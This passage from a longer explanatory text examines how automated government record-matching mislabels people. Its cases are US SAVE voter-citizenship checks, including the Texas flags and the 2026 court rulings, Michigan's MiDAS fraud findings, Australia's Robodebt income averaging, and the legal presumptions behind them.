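Telangana has also changed how it removes people from at least one programme. The central government flagged cardholders as suspicious if they had collected no rations for six months. Telangana treated the flag as a reason to send officials to investigate before it listed 76,842 names for deletion, according to Hyderabad News Hunt's *76,842 ration cards to be cancelled after ground-level verification*.

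A newer requirement could undo some of that progress. Cardholders must now complete an electronic identity check, for which the original deadline was 31 July 2026. By early October, about 82% of the checks in Hyderabad were complete, according to the Telugu newspaper Andhra Jyothy's *2 నెలలైనా 63శాతమే!* (2026). If the state treats people who haven't completed the check as ineligible, it will make the same inference Wisconsin made from unanswered postcards.

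Haryana has kept its family database and added grievance camps, where officials review disputed records. The Tribune reported that Bala Devi's pension stopped because the database listed her as dead, and that she went to a camp in person after two sworn statements failed to correct the record. In Fatehabad district, a widower discovered that officials had recorded him as dead along with his wife. A district official told The Tribune that this happened because the widower's Aadhaar card was not up to date in the family database.

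## "Non-citizen": citizenship checks on US voter rolls, 2025–2026

A US system that checks voters' citizenship matches records by number, as the Haryana system did. The Haryana errors were in the entries from the start, but the US errors come from entries that were correct when made and have since gone out of date. The people mislabelled are mostly immigrants who have since become citizens.

Only citizens may vote in US federal elections, and people declare that they are citizens when they register. States can check these declarations with SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), a Department of Homeland Security system. Congress ordered it in 1986 so that agencies could check the immigration status of non-citizens who applied for benefits. States have used it to check voters since 2005.

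### What changed in 2025

The old SAVE searched mainly immigration records. An official had to enter the person's immigration number, which election offices often don't know. Most people born in the United States have no such number, so the system usually couldn't confirm that they were citizens.

In March 2025 President Trump ordered Homeland Security to give election officials a way to check everyone on their rolls. The new version opened on 22 May. The ruling in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026) describes three main changes:

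| | Old SAVE | New SAVE |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Mainly those with immigration records | Anyone with a Social Security number, including people born in the United States |
| What the official enters | An immigration number | An immigration number, a full Social Security number or its last four digits |
| Size of a request | One person | A whole list |

A state now uploads a spreadsheet of names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. Homeland Security sends it to the Social Security Administration, which compares each line with the Numident, the master record that also holds dates of death. The agency reports whether the number, name and birth date match, whether the person is recorded as dead, and what citizenship code the record contains. Code A means a US citizen, and code B means a non-citizen allowed to work. Most other codes also stand for kinds of non-citizen, and some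 records have no code.

If the code is A, the state receives "U.S. Citizen (per SSA Record)" and the check ends. If the code indicates a non-citizen and either the state or Social Security has an immigration number for the person, SAVE searches 16 more federal systems. An analyst then looks into any case that is still unsettled, using paper files if necessary. The Department of Justice described these steps in *U.S. Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the government's request that the Supreme Court let it keep using the system.

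If there is no immigration number, the search stops and the state receives the response "Immigration Enumerator Required – Resubmit with Additional Information". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that election offices probably don't have this number. Without it, the only way forward is to ask the voter for proof of citizenship. A naturalised citizen therefore gets the careful search only if someone has kept their immigration number.

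SAVE can also return "Deceased (per SSA record)", so a false death entry can now reach election offices as well as banks.

### A field that goes out of date

Suppose a woman moves from Peru to Texas in 2008 with permission to work and applies for a Social Security number. The agency correctly gives her code B. In 2018 she becomes a citizen and registers to vote. In 2025 her code is probably still B, because people don't have to tell Social Security about a change of citizenship until they ask for a replacement card or claim a benefit.

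The gap does little harm in Social Security's own work, since becoming a citizen often doesn't change what the agency owes someone. The agency cautioned that the information is accurate for its own programs but "if used later for other purposes, it may not be current".

Updating the record early can also be difficult. One member of the League of Women Voters, a voting-rights organisation, tried and failed to correct the code before Virginia's November 2025 elections, according to the federal appeals court ruling *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (D.C. Circuit, 2026).

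The base-rate effect also makes code B weaker evidence of non-citizenship on a voter roll than in the Social Security file. Most people in the file with that code are probably still foreigners. But registered voters have declared that they are citizens, which few foreigners do, so a much larger share of those with code B will have naturalised since it was recorded.

### Texas: 2,724 "potential noncitizens"

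Texas ran about 18 million registrations through SAVE and announced in October 2025 that 2,724 of them, about one in 6,600, had come back as "potential noncitizens". County officials sent notices, and a voter who didn't supply proof of citizenship within 30 days could lose their registration.

Four League members who were treated this way, all naturalised citizens with outdated Social Security records, gave sworn statements. Two sent proof in time and stayed registered. The other two lost their registrations, one without knowing it. That voter had to phone election officials several times to find out what had happened, and then submit the registration forms again. Both registrations were still cancelled when they gave their statements.

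The state already had evidence that many of the flagged people were citizens. On 29 July 2026, about nine months after the announcement, its elections director, Christina Adkins, told counties that the Texas Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences, held proof of citizenship for some of them. These people had supplied it when they registered to vote or applied for a licence or identity card. *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens* (Contreras, 2026) reported that counties were to reinstate any of these people they had removed. By September the state had confirmed at least 578 of the 2,724 as citizens.

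Checking the licence records first would have spared those 578 people a letter asking for proof of citizenship that another state department already had. Texas had reason to check earlier, because an investigation in Travis County, which includes Austin, had found that a quarter of the people SAVE flagged there had already proved their citizenship. Texas did not dispute that figure in court, and the later statewide share was similar, at 21% (578 people).

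### Where "potential" dropped out

The wording grew more definite as the result moved from one office to the next. The table follows the path that a naturalised voter with no immigration number on file could take:

| Source | Wording |
|---|---|
| Social Security record | Code B: legal alien, eligible to work |
| SAVE response to the state | "Immigration Enumerator Required – Resubmit with Additional Information" |
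| Texas's count of flagged voters | "potential noncitizens" |
| Texas press release, 20 October 2025 | "individuals who are deemed non-citizens" |
| Notice to one flagged voter | SAVE records show that the voter is not a US citizen |

The SAVE response is a request for more data. Texas reasonably treated it as grounds for suspicion, but then treated it as a finding. The press release said that people "deemed non-citizens" who had voted would be referred to the state's attorney general for investigation. Voting as a non-citizen is a federal crime, so omitting a qualifier such as "potential" turned a query about paperwork into something close to an accusation.

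The Department of Justice argued in its request to the Supreme Court that SAVE "never definitively asserts that a person is not a U.S. citizen". That is true of the response in the table. But the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia lists "Lawful Permanent Resident" among the results that a state may receive after the longer search, and only non-citizens can be lawful permanent residents. Gregory Katsas, the appeals judge who sided with the government, also included "a non-citizen status" among the possible responses.

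### Non-citizens, citizens and people who did not reply

By mid-September 2026 Texas and the federal government had announced charges against seven people over non-citizen voting, and the state had referred 117 for investigation, according to Contreras (2026), in *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people*. If all 117 were among the people SAVE flagged, the 2,724 divide as follows:

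| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as citizens | at least 578 | 21% |
| Referred for investigation | 117 | 4% |
| Neither | at most 2,029 | 74% |

A referral is not proof, and it is unclear whether SAVE had flagged all seven people charged. The large remaining group must be a mixture. It probably includes non-citizens who registered but never voted, since the state had said it would refer only those who voted. It may also include citizens who never showed the licensing department proof of citizenship, and people who have moved or died.

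Nobody has published how many of the 2,724 lost their registrations because they failed to reply. In July a county elections administrator said there was no exact number even for total cancellations. A cancellation after 30 days without a reply doesn't show that the voter was a non-citizen, although the voter roll looks the same in either case.

Not replying is some evidence that a person isn't a citizen, because a non-citizen has good reason not to answer a letter that mentions possible prosecution, while a citizen can resolve the matter by sending a copy of a passport. But if half of the 578 known citizens didn't reply, and everyone else on the list was a non-citizen who also didn't reply, then 289 of the 2,435 people who didn't reply, or 12%, would still be citizens. The second assumption favors the system, because the rest of the list could include citizens who haven't been identified.

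The rule for weighing the two kinds of harm, used earlier to decide whether to stop Maria Keller's pension, also applies here. At most 2,146 of the flagged people were non-citizens, or 3.7 for every confirmed citizen. Cancelling everyone on the list would therefore do less harm than leaving them all registered only if removing a citizen were less than 3.7 times as bad as leaving a non-citizen on the roll. Many people would put the ratio higher, particularly if most of the non-citizens never vote. Writing to all 2,724 people is much easier to justify. The problem is the rule that cancels a person's registration if they don't answer the letter.

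Federal law gives people who seem to have moved two general elections to respond, but a suspected non-citizen in Texas had 30 days.

Missouri barred flagged voters from voting while officials checked them, whereas Texas let them keep voting until the deadline passed. In Missouri, the label therefore took effect before anyone had looked at the case, and a citizen whom SAVE flagged shortly before an election could miss it even if the check later cleared them. Wisconsin handled doubtful registrations more mildly, by listing suspected movers in separate poll books.

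### What the accuracy figures measure

There is a reasonable case for the system. By September 2026 the new SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635, or about one in 2,300, as potential non-citizens, according to government figures in NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). Nearly everyone else passed without having to produce a document, including millions of US-born citizens whom the old version could not have confirmed.

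Homeland Security's standard agreement also requires states to seek further verification, and to give voters notice and a hearing or similar protection before removing them. The referrals and charges in Texas suggest that the check found some people who should not have been on the roll.

The Department of Justice calls the updated system more accurate than the old one and points out that no court has found otherwise. The district judge wrote that the new system had produced inaccurate matches but didn't compare its error rate with the old one's. Adkins said that SAVE had "some inaccurate information" but that most of its data agreed with the licensing records.

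All of this can be true while many of the labels are wrong, as the Texas figures show:

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What share of all registrations did SAVE wrongly flag? | 578 of about 18 million | at least 0.003% |
| What share of the flagged people were citizens? | 578 of 2,724 | at least 21% |

By the first measure, the system is more than 99.99% accurate, provided it missed few non-citizens. But most of the 18 million are presumably people born in the United States, whose records wouldn't need to change. Including them raises the average accuracy, which therefore shows little about the risk to other voters. Texas hasn't published how many naturalised citizens are on its roll. If there were a million, SAVE would have wrongly flagged about one in 1,700 of them, compared with one in 31,000 of all registered voters.

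The second measure matters most to an official with a list of flagged names. If the Texas share held nationally, about 6,000 of the 28,635 flagged voters would be citizens. The share may not hold, because states differ in how many naturalised voters they have and in whether they supply immigration numbers, which trigger the longer search.

Adkins's comparison with the licensing records is weaker support than it seems, because when both records say "non-citizen", both may be out of date. Someone who got a Social Security number and a driving licence as a foreigner and later naturalised could still be listed as a non-citizen in both. As with Maria Keller's first name and sex, two pieces of evidence that tend to be wrong together are weaker evidence than two independent ones. A licensing record that contains proof of citizenship is far more informative, because people rarely lose their citizenship.

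The government also argues that the old SAVE would have failed to confirm even more people, so the update can't have harmed anyone. That is probably true of a single query. Naturalised citizens had trouble with the old version too, and federal appeals courts had let them challenge its use in Florida and Arizona. But Texas could hardly have checked 18 million names in a system that accepted one at a time and required immigration numbers. An update can lower the error rate per query and still raise the number of citizens who have to prove their status, because states run so many more queries. According to Katsas's dissent, SAVE handled about 25 million queries in fiscal year 2024 and 200 million in 2025.

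### The June 2026 ruling

The League of Women Voters and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued in September 2025. On 22 June 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for them and set the new system aside.

Before reaching the merits, the judge had to decide whether the federal government had caused the voters any harm, which depended on who had made the decision. The federal government said Texas had. SAVE only reports what federal records can confirm, and under its standard agreement states are warned not to read a response as an opinion on anyone's rights. Texas, which had joined the case to defend the system, replied that "[n]o voter is cancelled from the rolls based solely on a SAVE response", because the state first asks for more proof. On these accounts, the federal government hadn't judged the voter's case and the state had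 only followed up a federal result, so a voter who missed the state's letter could lose their registration without anyone having concluded that they were a non-citizen.

Sooknanan held that having to prove one's citizenship again is itself an injury, and that the states' reaction to a SAVE result was predictable. The federal government's standard agreement supports the second point, since it directs states to ask for proof of citizenship after any response other than "U.S. citizen". The government had nonetheless called the reaction the states' free choice. Sooknanan also compared a false "non-citizen" label to defamation, because it implies a crime if the person has registered or voted.

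Sooknanan drew her findings on reliability largely from the agencies' own files. In internal privacy reviews in July and September 2025, Homeland Security wrote that "[s]hortfalls in data accuracy" in the Social Security records could cause "incomplete or false results". The department still ran SAVE assuming those records were accurate. Sooknanan concluded that the agencies had combined citizenship data "that they knew to be unreliable".

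The ruling itself rests on privacy and procedure, for three reasons:

1. The Social Security Act makes certain Social Security numbers and related records confidential, and the new system disclosed them.
2. The Privacy Act forbids agencies to share records without the person's consent, except for purposes compatible with the one for which they collected them. Social Security had collected its data to run benefits and establish who may work, not to check voters. The agencies also had to give 30 days' notice of the new use. They launched the system in May 2025 and published the notices in October and November.
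3. The agencies acted arbitrarily, because they changed the system without first considering public comments or the people who had relied on the old rules.

The Privacy Act also requires agencies to keep accurate records. Sooknanan thought it "evident" that the agencies had violated this duty, but she did not base her decision on that violation. She also did not rule on a claim under the act's computer-matching rules. A higher court could therefore settle the case without deciding how reliable a citizenship label has to be.

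### The stay

On 4 September the D.C. Circuit refused, by two votes to one, to suspend the ruling while the government appealed. The government mainly argued that the confidentiality rule covers only records kept under laws passed since October 1990, and that Social Security has collected its data under older laws. It first raised this argument after the ruling against it. The majority declined to rely on the argument and also doubted it, partly because each check creates a new record and Social Security gives Homeland Security the full Social Security number when a state supplies only four digits.

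The appeals court judges also disagreed about who should bear the mistakes in the meantime. Katsas thought it unfair to burden states that must keep accurate rolls and can't get reliable citizenship information anywhere else. The majority answered that states had done this work for decades with the older tools, and saw no reason to put the risk of error on eligible citizens. A federal court in Florida had ordered Homeland Security to restore the new functions for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio under an earlier settlement, so whether a voter faced the new check depended on the state.

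On 25 September 2026, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the Supreme Court granted the government's request and suspended Sooknanan's ruling until the appeal ends. If the losing side then asks the Supreme Court to hear the case, the suspension continues until the Court has dealt with that too. The order doesn't decide whether the new SAVE is lawful.

The majority's reasoning, as NPR quoted it, concerned the approaching midterm elections. Federal law bans systematic removals from voter rolls in the 90 days before a federal election but allows officials to look into individual voters, and the majority said Sooknanan's ruling prevented them from using the new SAVE for that. The appeals court had noted that the old version was still available for individual queries. However, officials couldn't use that version without the voter's immigration number.

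Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan. She objected that the majority had not considered the harm if the system kept running, such as states cancelling the registrations of recently naturalised citizens or making them prove their citizenship before voting. By then Texas had confirmed several hundred such mistakes. In its request, filed on 8 September, the government had still described the problem as four voters in one state, the number who had given statements in the lawsuit.

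The Court's docket listed no further step by 29 November. The 90-day ban ended with the election on 3 November, so while the stay lasts, states can again run their whole rolls through SAVE and cancel registrations based on the results. The Social Security code doesn't change when a voter sends proof of citizenship to a county, so the next check could flag the same people again unless the state has recorded that proof.

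## "Fraud" and "debt": Michigan's unemployment system and Australia's Robodebt

Unemployed workers in Michigan who didn't answer a questionnaire could be found to have committed intentional fraud and billed for five times the benefits in dispute. Texas voters could similarly lose their registration for not answering a letter about their citizenship. In Australia, the welfare agency used estimates of people's earnings as proof that they owed it money. Michigan and Australia have since paid compensation.

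### How silence became fraud in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. A case usually opened when a former employer disputed a claim or when the program found a mismatch between someone's benefits and the wages that employers had reported. Employers reported wages as quarterly totals, and MiDAS divided each total evenly among the quarter's 13 weeks. The dissent in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, a 2023 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, gives the example of a woman who drew benefits in January and earned $1,300 at a new job in March. MiDAS would credit her with $100 in every week, including the January weeks when she had no job, and flag her January benefits as improper.

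A mismatch like this is a fair reason to ask questions. The form that MiDAS sent, however, was headed "Request for Information Relative to Possible Ineligibility or Disqualification" and never mentioned fraud. It asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and the program ignored the answer "No". The outcome depended on a second question, "Why do you believe you were entitled to benefits?", which offered eight answers:

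| Claimant's response | Result |
|---|---|
| Needed the money; someone else reported for me; someone else filed my claim | Fraud |
| Had not yet been paid when reporting; gave net pay instead of gross; did not understand how to report; thought the employer reported it | Overpayment by mistake |
| Other | Case leaves the automatic process |
| No reply by the deadline | Fraud |

Most people who claim unemployment benefits need the money, and that need doesn't show that they lied. MiDAS could not determine what anyone had intended, according to *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in the same lawsuit.

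Claimants who dealt with the agency online had ten days to reply, and those who used paper had 14. But the program searched back six years, so many of the people it questioned had long since stopped claiming benefits. Online claimants received a generic email telling them to check their account on the agency's website. Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013. The questionnaire appeared in her account in May 2014, and she didn't answer it. A year later the agency found that she had committed fraud and charged her $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. She discovered the full amount on her credit report while considering bankruptcy. She admitted that she had occasionally deleted the agency's emails and had left its letters unread, because she was no longer seeking benefits.

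MiDAS sent paper letters to whatever address it had on file. The post office returned thousands of them, and nobody at the agency followed up. Claimants who received the finding had 30 days to appeal, but state auditors found that over 90% of calls to the phone number on the letters went unanswered. After the 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment, with interest at 1% a month. If the person didn't pay, it intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

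The U.S. Department of Labor found that most of the automatic fraud findings came from a failure to reply. Silence is evidence of fraud only if guilty people are less likely to reply than innocent ones. Suppose one flagged claimant in five had committed fraud, and 90% of the guilty and 80% of the innocent did not reply. Silence would then raise the probability of fraud from 20% to 22%. Courts generally accept a presumption only if the proven fact makes the presumed one likely, and an unread message from an agency that someone no longer deals with hardly makes fraud likely.

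### What the state's review found

The agency switched off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed them. Its final results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency had reached the finding | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
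| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, these make about 44,100 reversals, or 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

An earlier figure of 93% became better known. It came from the first partial review, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported in December 2016. According to the Sixth Circuit dissent, that review covered 22,427 cases and others have since questioned its result. The 85% figure is the better estimate because it covers all the cases that software decided alone.

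Cases that an investigator had handled were about half as likely to be wrong as those handled automatically. This suggests that involving a person helped, but it is unclear how much, because the agency didn't assign cases to investigators at random. For instance, a claimant who answered "Other" left the automatic process, so investigators may have seen more claimants who had explained themselves.

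The 44% is also very high for cases that a person had supposedly examined. Part of the reason is that staff could apply the same decision rules as the software, under which an unanswered questionnaire meant fraud. They also used the same wage figures, so their review wasn't an independent check on those figures. The agency had published interim results for 14,454 of the investigator cases in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). It had reversed 47.5% of them, and 72% of those reversals were due to averaging wages over a quarter, a practice that the U.S. Department of Labor had since disallowed. The other reversals amounted to about 13% of the findings it reviewed.

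A reversal doesn't always mean that the person owed nothing. According to the agency, most people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. The program had often found a real mismatch but wrongly treated it as fraud, which carried a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. In the averaging cases, the agency reversed the finding unless the employer supplied weekly wages. Many employers didn't, so a few of the reversed findings may have been right.

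The findings that survived aren't all reliable either. Kristen Mendyk, who had moved and says she never received her questionnaires, maintained that she reported a wrong amount by mistake, but during her bankruptcy she signed a court agreement admitting fraud and promising to pay $6,793.70.

The agency gained from the errors. Its operating fund grew by $152 million while it used MiDAS, according to the Sixth Circuit dissent.

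### The lawsuits over MiDAS

Michigan settled a federal case, *Zynda v. Arwood*, by agreeing to suspend collection of the automated debts and review the fraud findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) described the deal as putting into writing what the agency had done since August 2015. The legislature then banned fraud findings based only on computer-identified discrepancies.

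Cahoo, Mendyk and others sought damages from officials and contractors. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let them pursue their claim that the state had taken their property without a fair process. But the district court refused to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, and in 2023 the Sixth Circuit granted immunity to the last two officials in the case, with one judge dissenting. The claims against two contractors were still pending then.

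The majority agreed that it "does not make sense to empower a computer program to make fraud findings". But the remaining four plaintiffs had lost no current benefits. The agency took their money or refused them new benefits months or years after sending them notices and offering appeals, and no earlier case had clearly established that this was unlawful. The court therefore didn't decide whether the questionnaires were constitutional.

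The judges disagreed about the status of the word "fraud" in a claimant's file. The majority called it an internal red flag that marked people for further review. The dissent considered it a finding of guilt with a penalty attached, so the agency had to give a fair hearing before making it. Australian judges had divided over a similar question in *Pintarich* (2018), about a computer-generated letter from the tax office. MiDAS's design supports the dissent, since the program could begin collecting after 30 days without any further step.

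The second lawsuit went better for claimants. Grant Bauserman had drawn benefits for about six months when the agency charged him $19,910 for fraud in December 2014. He protested in time, but the agency still intercepted his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it reviewed the information he had sent, declared its findings void and returned the money.

In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their rights under Michigan's constitution, unless another adequate remedy exists. Two of the dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a right. The third, Justice Elizabeth Clement, objected that the majority had replaced the test lower courts had been using, though the plaintiffs had not asked it to, and she would have denied damages under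 the old test. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

### Robodebt: how an average created a debt

Australia made the averaging error on a larger scale. Between July 2015 and November 2019, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, its Department of Human Services compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax office figures. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the department spread a tax figure covering a longer period evenly across the fortnights.

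Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on benefit, correctly reporting no earnings. To show how a debt arises, assume an invented benefit of A$700 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings (A$26,000 / 26) | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
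| Benefit paid | none | A$700 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | none | A$700 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none | A$250 |

On the averaged figures, the department has overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and can claim A$5,850, but the true debt is zero. The tax office's total and the person's reports are both correct, and the only error is the division by 26.

Averaging can also understate a real debt. If someone earned A$500 a fortnight during the half of the year they were on benefit, without declaring it, and nothing in the other half, the average would be A$250 a fortnight. The department would claim A$975 when the person owed A$2,600.

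Income averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year, but those people seldom need benefits for only part of it. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on the scheme, explains in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that the assumption of steady income fails especially for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

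The department could still have used the average as a reason to check. A letter asking for payslips would have settled the example above in the claimant's favour. Instead, the department asked people to explain the difference and recorded a debt if they didn't. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, so people could need evidence of their pay from more than five years earlier. The department recovered the money from future benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

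The government asserted at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Unlike Michigan's review, these figures don't give an error rate, because when the department recalculated the debts properly, some people did owe money, and a few owed as much as it had already taken.

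### Who decided what

Deanna Amato challenged a debt of this kind in the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that it had not validly raised it. In the same month it announced that it would stop raising debts on averaging alone. A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former judge, reported in July 2023. The Federal Court quotes its account of how the scheme began:

- In late 2014 lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not fit the law. The department's policy staff added that debts calculated this way might be wrong.
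- In February 2015 officials in the Department of Human Services, which made the payments, put the idea to two ministers. Their paper passed on the advice that the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, approved further work on the plan, including on the legal changes.
- By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. It didn't mention averaging and said, falsely, that the way the government assessed income would stay the same.
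- Cabinet approved it. The wider package was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme.

The warning was therefore in writing before the scheme started, but the next document omitted it. Texas's press release similarly dropped the word "potential" from the state's count of flagged voters. In Australia, the omission meant that the paper ministers had when they approved the plan didn't describe its central step.

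The government continued Robodebt despite later legal advice that income averaging was unlawful and numerous tribunal decisions that rejected it as the basis for a debt. The judge in the 2026 case wrote that the lack of a legal basis was certainly clear by 2017, more than two years before the government stopped.

The commission called averaging "patently unreliable" in the preface reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the commission also strongly criticised two outside watchdogs, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner.

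### Refunds and settlements

In November 2020 the government agreed to repay the A$751 million and to add A$112 million, according to a timeline in The Conversation. The Federal Court approved the deal in June 2021. The government also agreed not to pursue the invalid debts, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they settled. Two claimants sought to reopen the case, alleging that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly disregarded that possibility. The government settled again, so no court ruled on the allegation. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved up to A$548.5 million more, of which A$475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs.

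People the government took money from can choose a fixed A$1,750 without providing evidence. Those who repaid nothing can receive A$1,000 but have to show that the demand harmed them. Anyone who wants more can apply for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. Services Australia expects the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individual ones in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

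SBS put the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. The unlawful debts and the two settlements add up to about that much, so the figure apparently includes roughly A$1 billion that the government demanded but never collected.

### A missing answer and an estimate

Michigan's MiDAS treated a missing answer as evidence of fraud, and Australia's Robodebt treated an estimate as evidence of debt. MiDAS also used estimates, averaging wages to decide whom to suspect, and Robodebt also relied on missing answers, turning its estimate into a debt when the person failed to explain it.

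The larger difference is that payslips can show whether a debt is correct, but fraud depends on what a person intended, which neither wage records nor an unopened message can show. The Australian department could have avoided most false debts by obtaining fortnightly income figures before demanding payment, though at a much higher cost per case. Better data would have helped Michigan identify overpayments, but someone would still have had to ask the claimant what happened to determine whether there was fraud.

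In both countries, people had to disprove the label with records that the government or an employer could obtain more easily. In Michigan, the problem was easy to notice in Khadija Cole's file. The agency's notice listed her wages as exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks, a sign that the figure was an average. She says she learned of the finding more than a year later, from a statement of debt.

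### Checks left to someone else

According to a 2021 ruling in Cahoo's case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, Susan Easton, whose team at the agency drafted the questionnaire, said that each form went to the legal department, then to the policy head, Stephen Geskey, and finally to the director. She could not recall anyone discussing whether the forms gave people a fair chance to respond. Geskey said he had not personally reviewed the legality of certain forms or of the averaging, although he had advised against the automatic rules for finding fraud.

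The staff who collected the money treated the finding as settled. Debra Singleton, who ran the unit that recovered overpayments, said her unit was not responsible for whether a finding was right. When people called with questions about a finding, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service. Doris Mitchell's unit, which prepared files used to contest claimants' bankruptcies, didn't check whether the fraud findings were valid and left the decision to sue to the attorney general's office.

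The director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, whose name appeared on the forms, testified that she knew of no real problems with the system. But she eventually ordered the automatic findings turned off after staff told her they were too frequent. When the U.S. Department of Labor warned that an automated system is not allowed to decide fraud, she replied that staff had searched the federal manuals and found no such limit.

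FAST Enterprises, which built MiDAS, said that it had followed the agency's instructions. CSG Government Solutions, which managed the project, said that it had no power to set the rules. But CSG had recommended averaging wages where better information was missing. It had also advised that an examiner review each decision the software proposed, and that a manager approve any departure from the proposal. The agency instead let the software decide alone. Even under CSG's process, an examiner would have found it easier to agree with the software than to overrule it, because only overruling it required a manager's approval.

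In Australia, Morrison told the Royal Commission that as a minister he set the policy direction and expected public servants "to get on and deliver it". Cabinet had a proposal stating that no new law was needed, which would suggest to a reader that lawyers had found no obstacle. Some officials knew that the legal advice had been the opposite, so they could not have believed that someone else had cleared the scheme.

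Whiteford had warned about income averaging in 2017, but he told ANU Reporter in *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he had thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

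## Presumptions in administrative law

Michigan could bill people for fraud because its rules treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of intent to deceive. Lawyers call this kind of rule a presumption. Once someone has proved one fact, the decision-maker infers a second, and anyone who disagrees has to disprove the second.

Many presumptions are sensible. Under Social Security's regulations, the agency presumes that a person has died if they have been missing from home for seven years and nobody has heard from them. A wife can then claim survivor's benefits without a death certificate. The agency can defeat the claim with evidence that her husband is alive or had some other reason to disappear. The presumption helps the wife, who has less evidence than the agency. When an agency presumes that a pensioner is dead because her record matches a line on a list, the presumption helps the agency,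 even though it already has more evidence than she does.

### Three strengths and two burdens

Presumptions differ in how firmly they bind the official who applies them. Suppose the pension agency has matched Maria Keller's record to the list of deaths:

| Type | What the official does with the match | What Keller can do |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | May conclude that she is dead, but doesn't have to | Argue that the match is weak, or produce evidence |
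| Rebuttable | Must treat her as dead unless she produces evidence against it | Produce evidence |
| Conclusive | Must treat her as dead | Nothing |

A conclusive presumption is in effect a different rule. If no evidence can help Keller, the agency is ending the pensions of people who match the list, whether or not they have died.

A rebuttable presumption can put either of two burdens on Keller. The *burden of production* is the duty to produce some evidence. The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the decision-maker, so the party who bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In US federal civil cases, Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence normally shifts only the burden of production. If Keller sends a signed letter, the agency has to persuade the court that she is dead, using the match and any other evidence it can find. If the burden of persuasion had shifted too,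 she would have to show that she is probably alive, and an official who suspected that a relative had forged the letter could rule against her without any evidence of forgery.

### The link between the two facts

The US Supreme Court set the basic test for presumptions in *Mobile, Jackson & Kansas City Railroad v. Turnipseed* (1910). Under a Mississippi law, proof that a running train had injured someone counted as evidence that the railroad had been careless. The estate of a foreman killed in a derailment relied on it. The Court upheld the law because there was "some rational connection between the fact proved and the ultimate fact presumed". Trains seldom derail unless someone has been careless, and the railroad knew far more about the accident than the foreman's family did. The burden on the railroad was also light, because the presumption ended as soon as the company produced evidence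 of its own.

In 1929, the Court struck down a similar Georgia law in *Western & Atlantic Railroad v. Henderson*. The case involved a collision at a road crossing, which could as easily have been the driver's fault as the railroad's. The jury could also weigh the presumption as evidence against the testimony of the railroad's witnesses.

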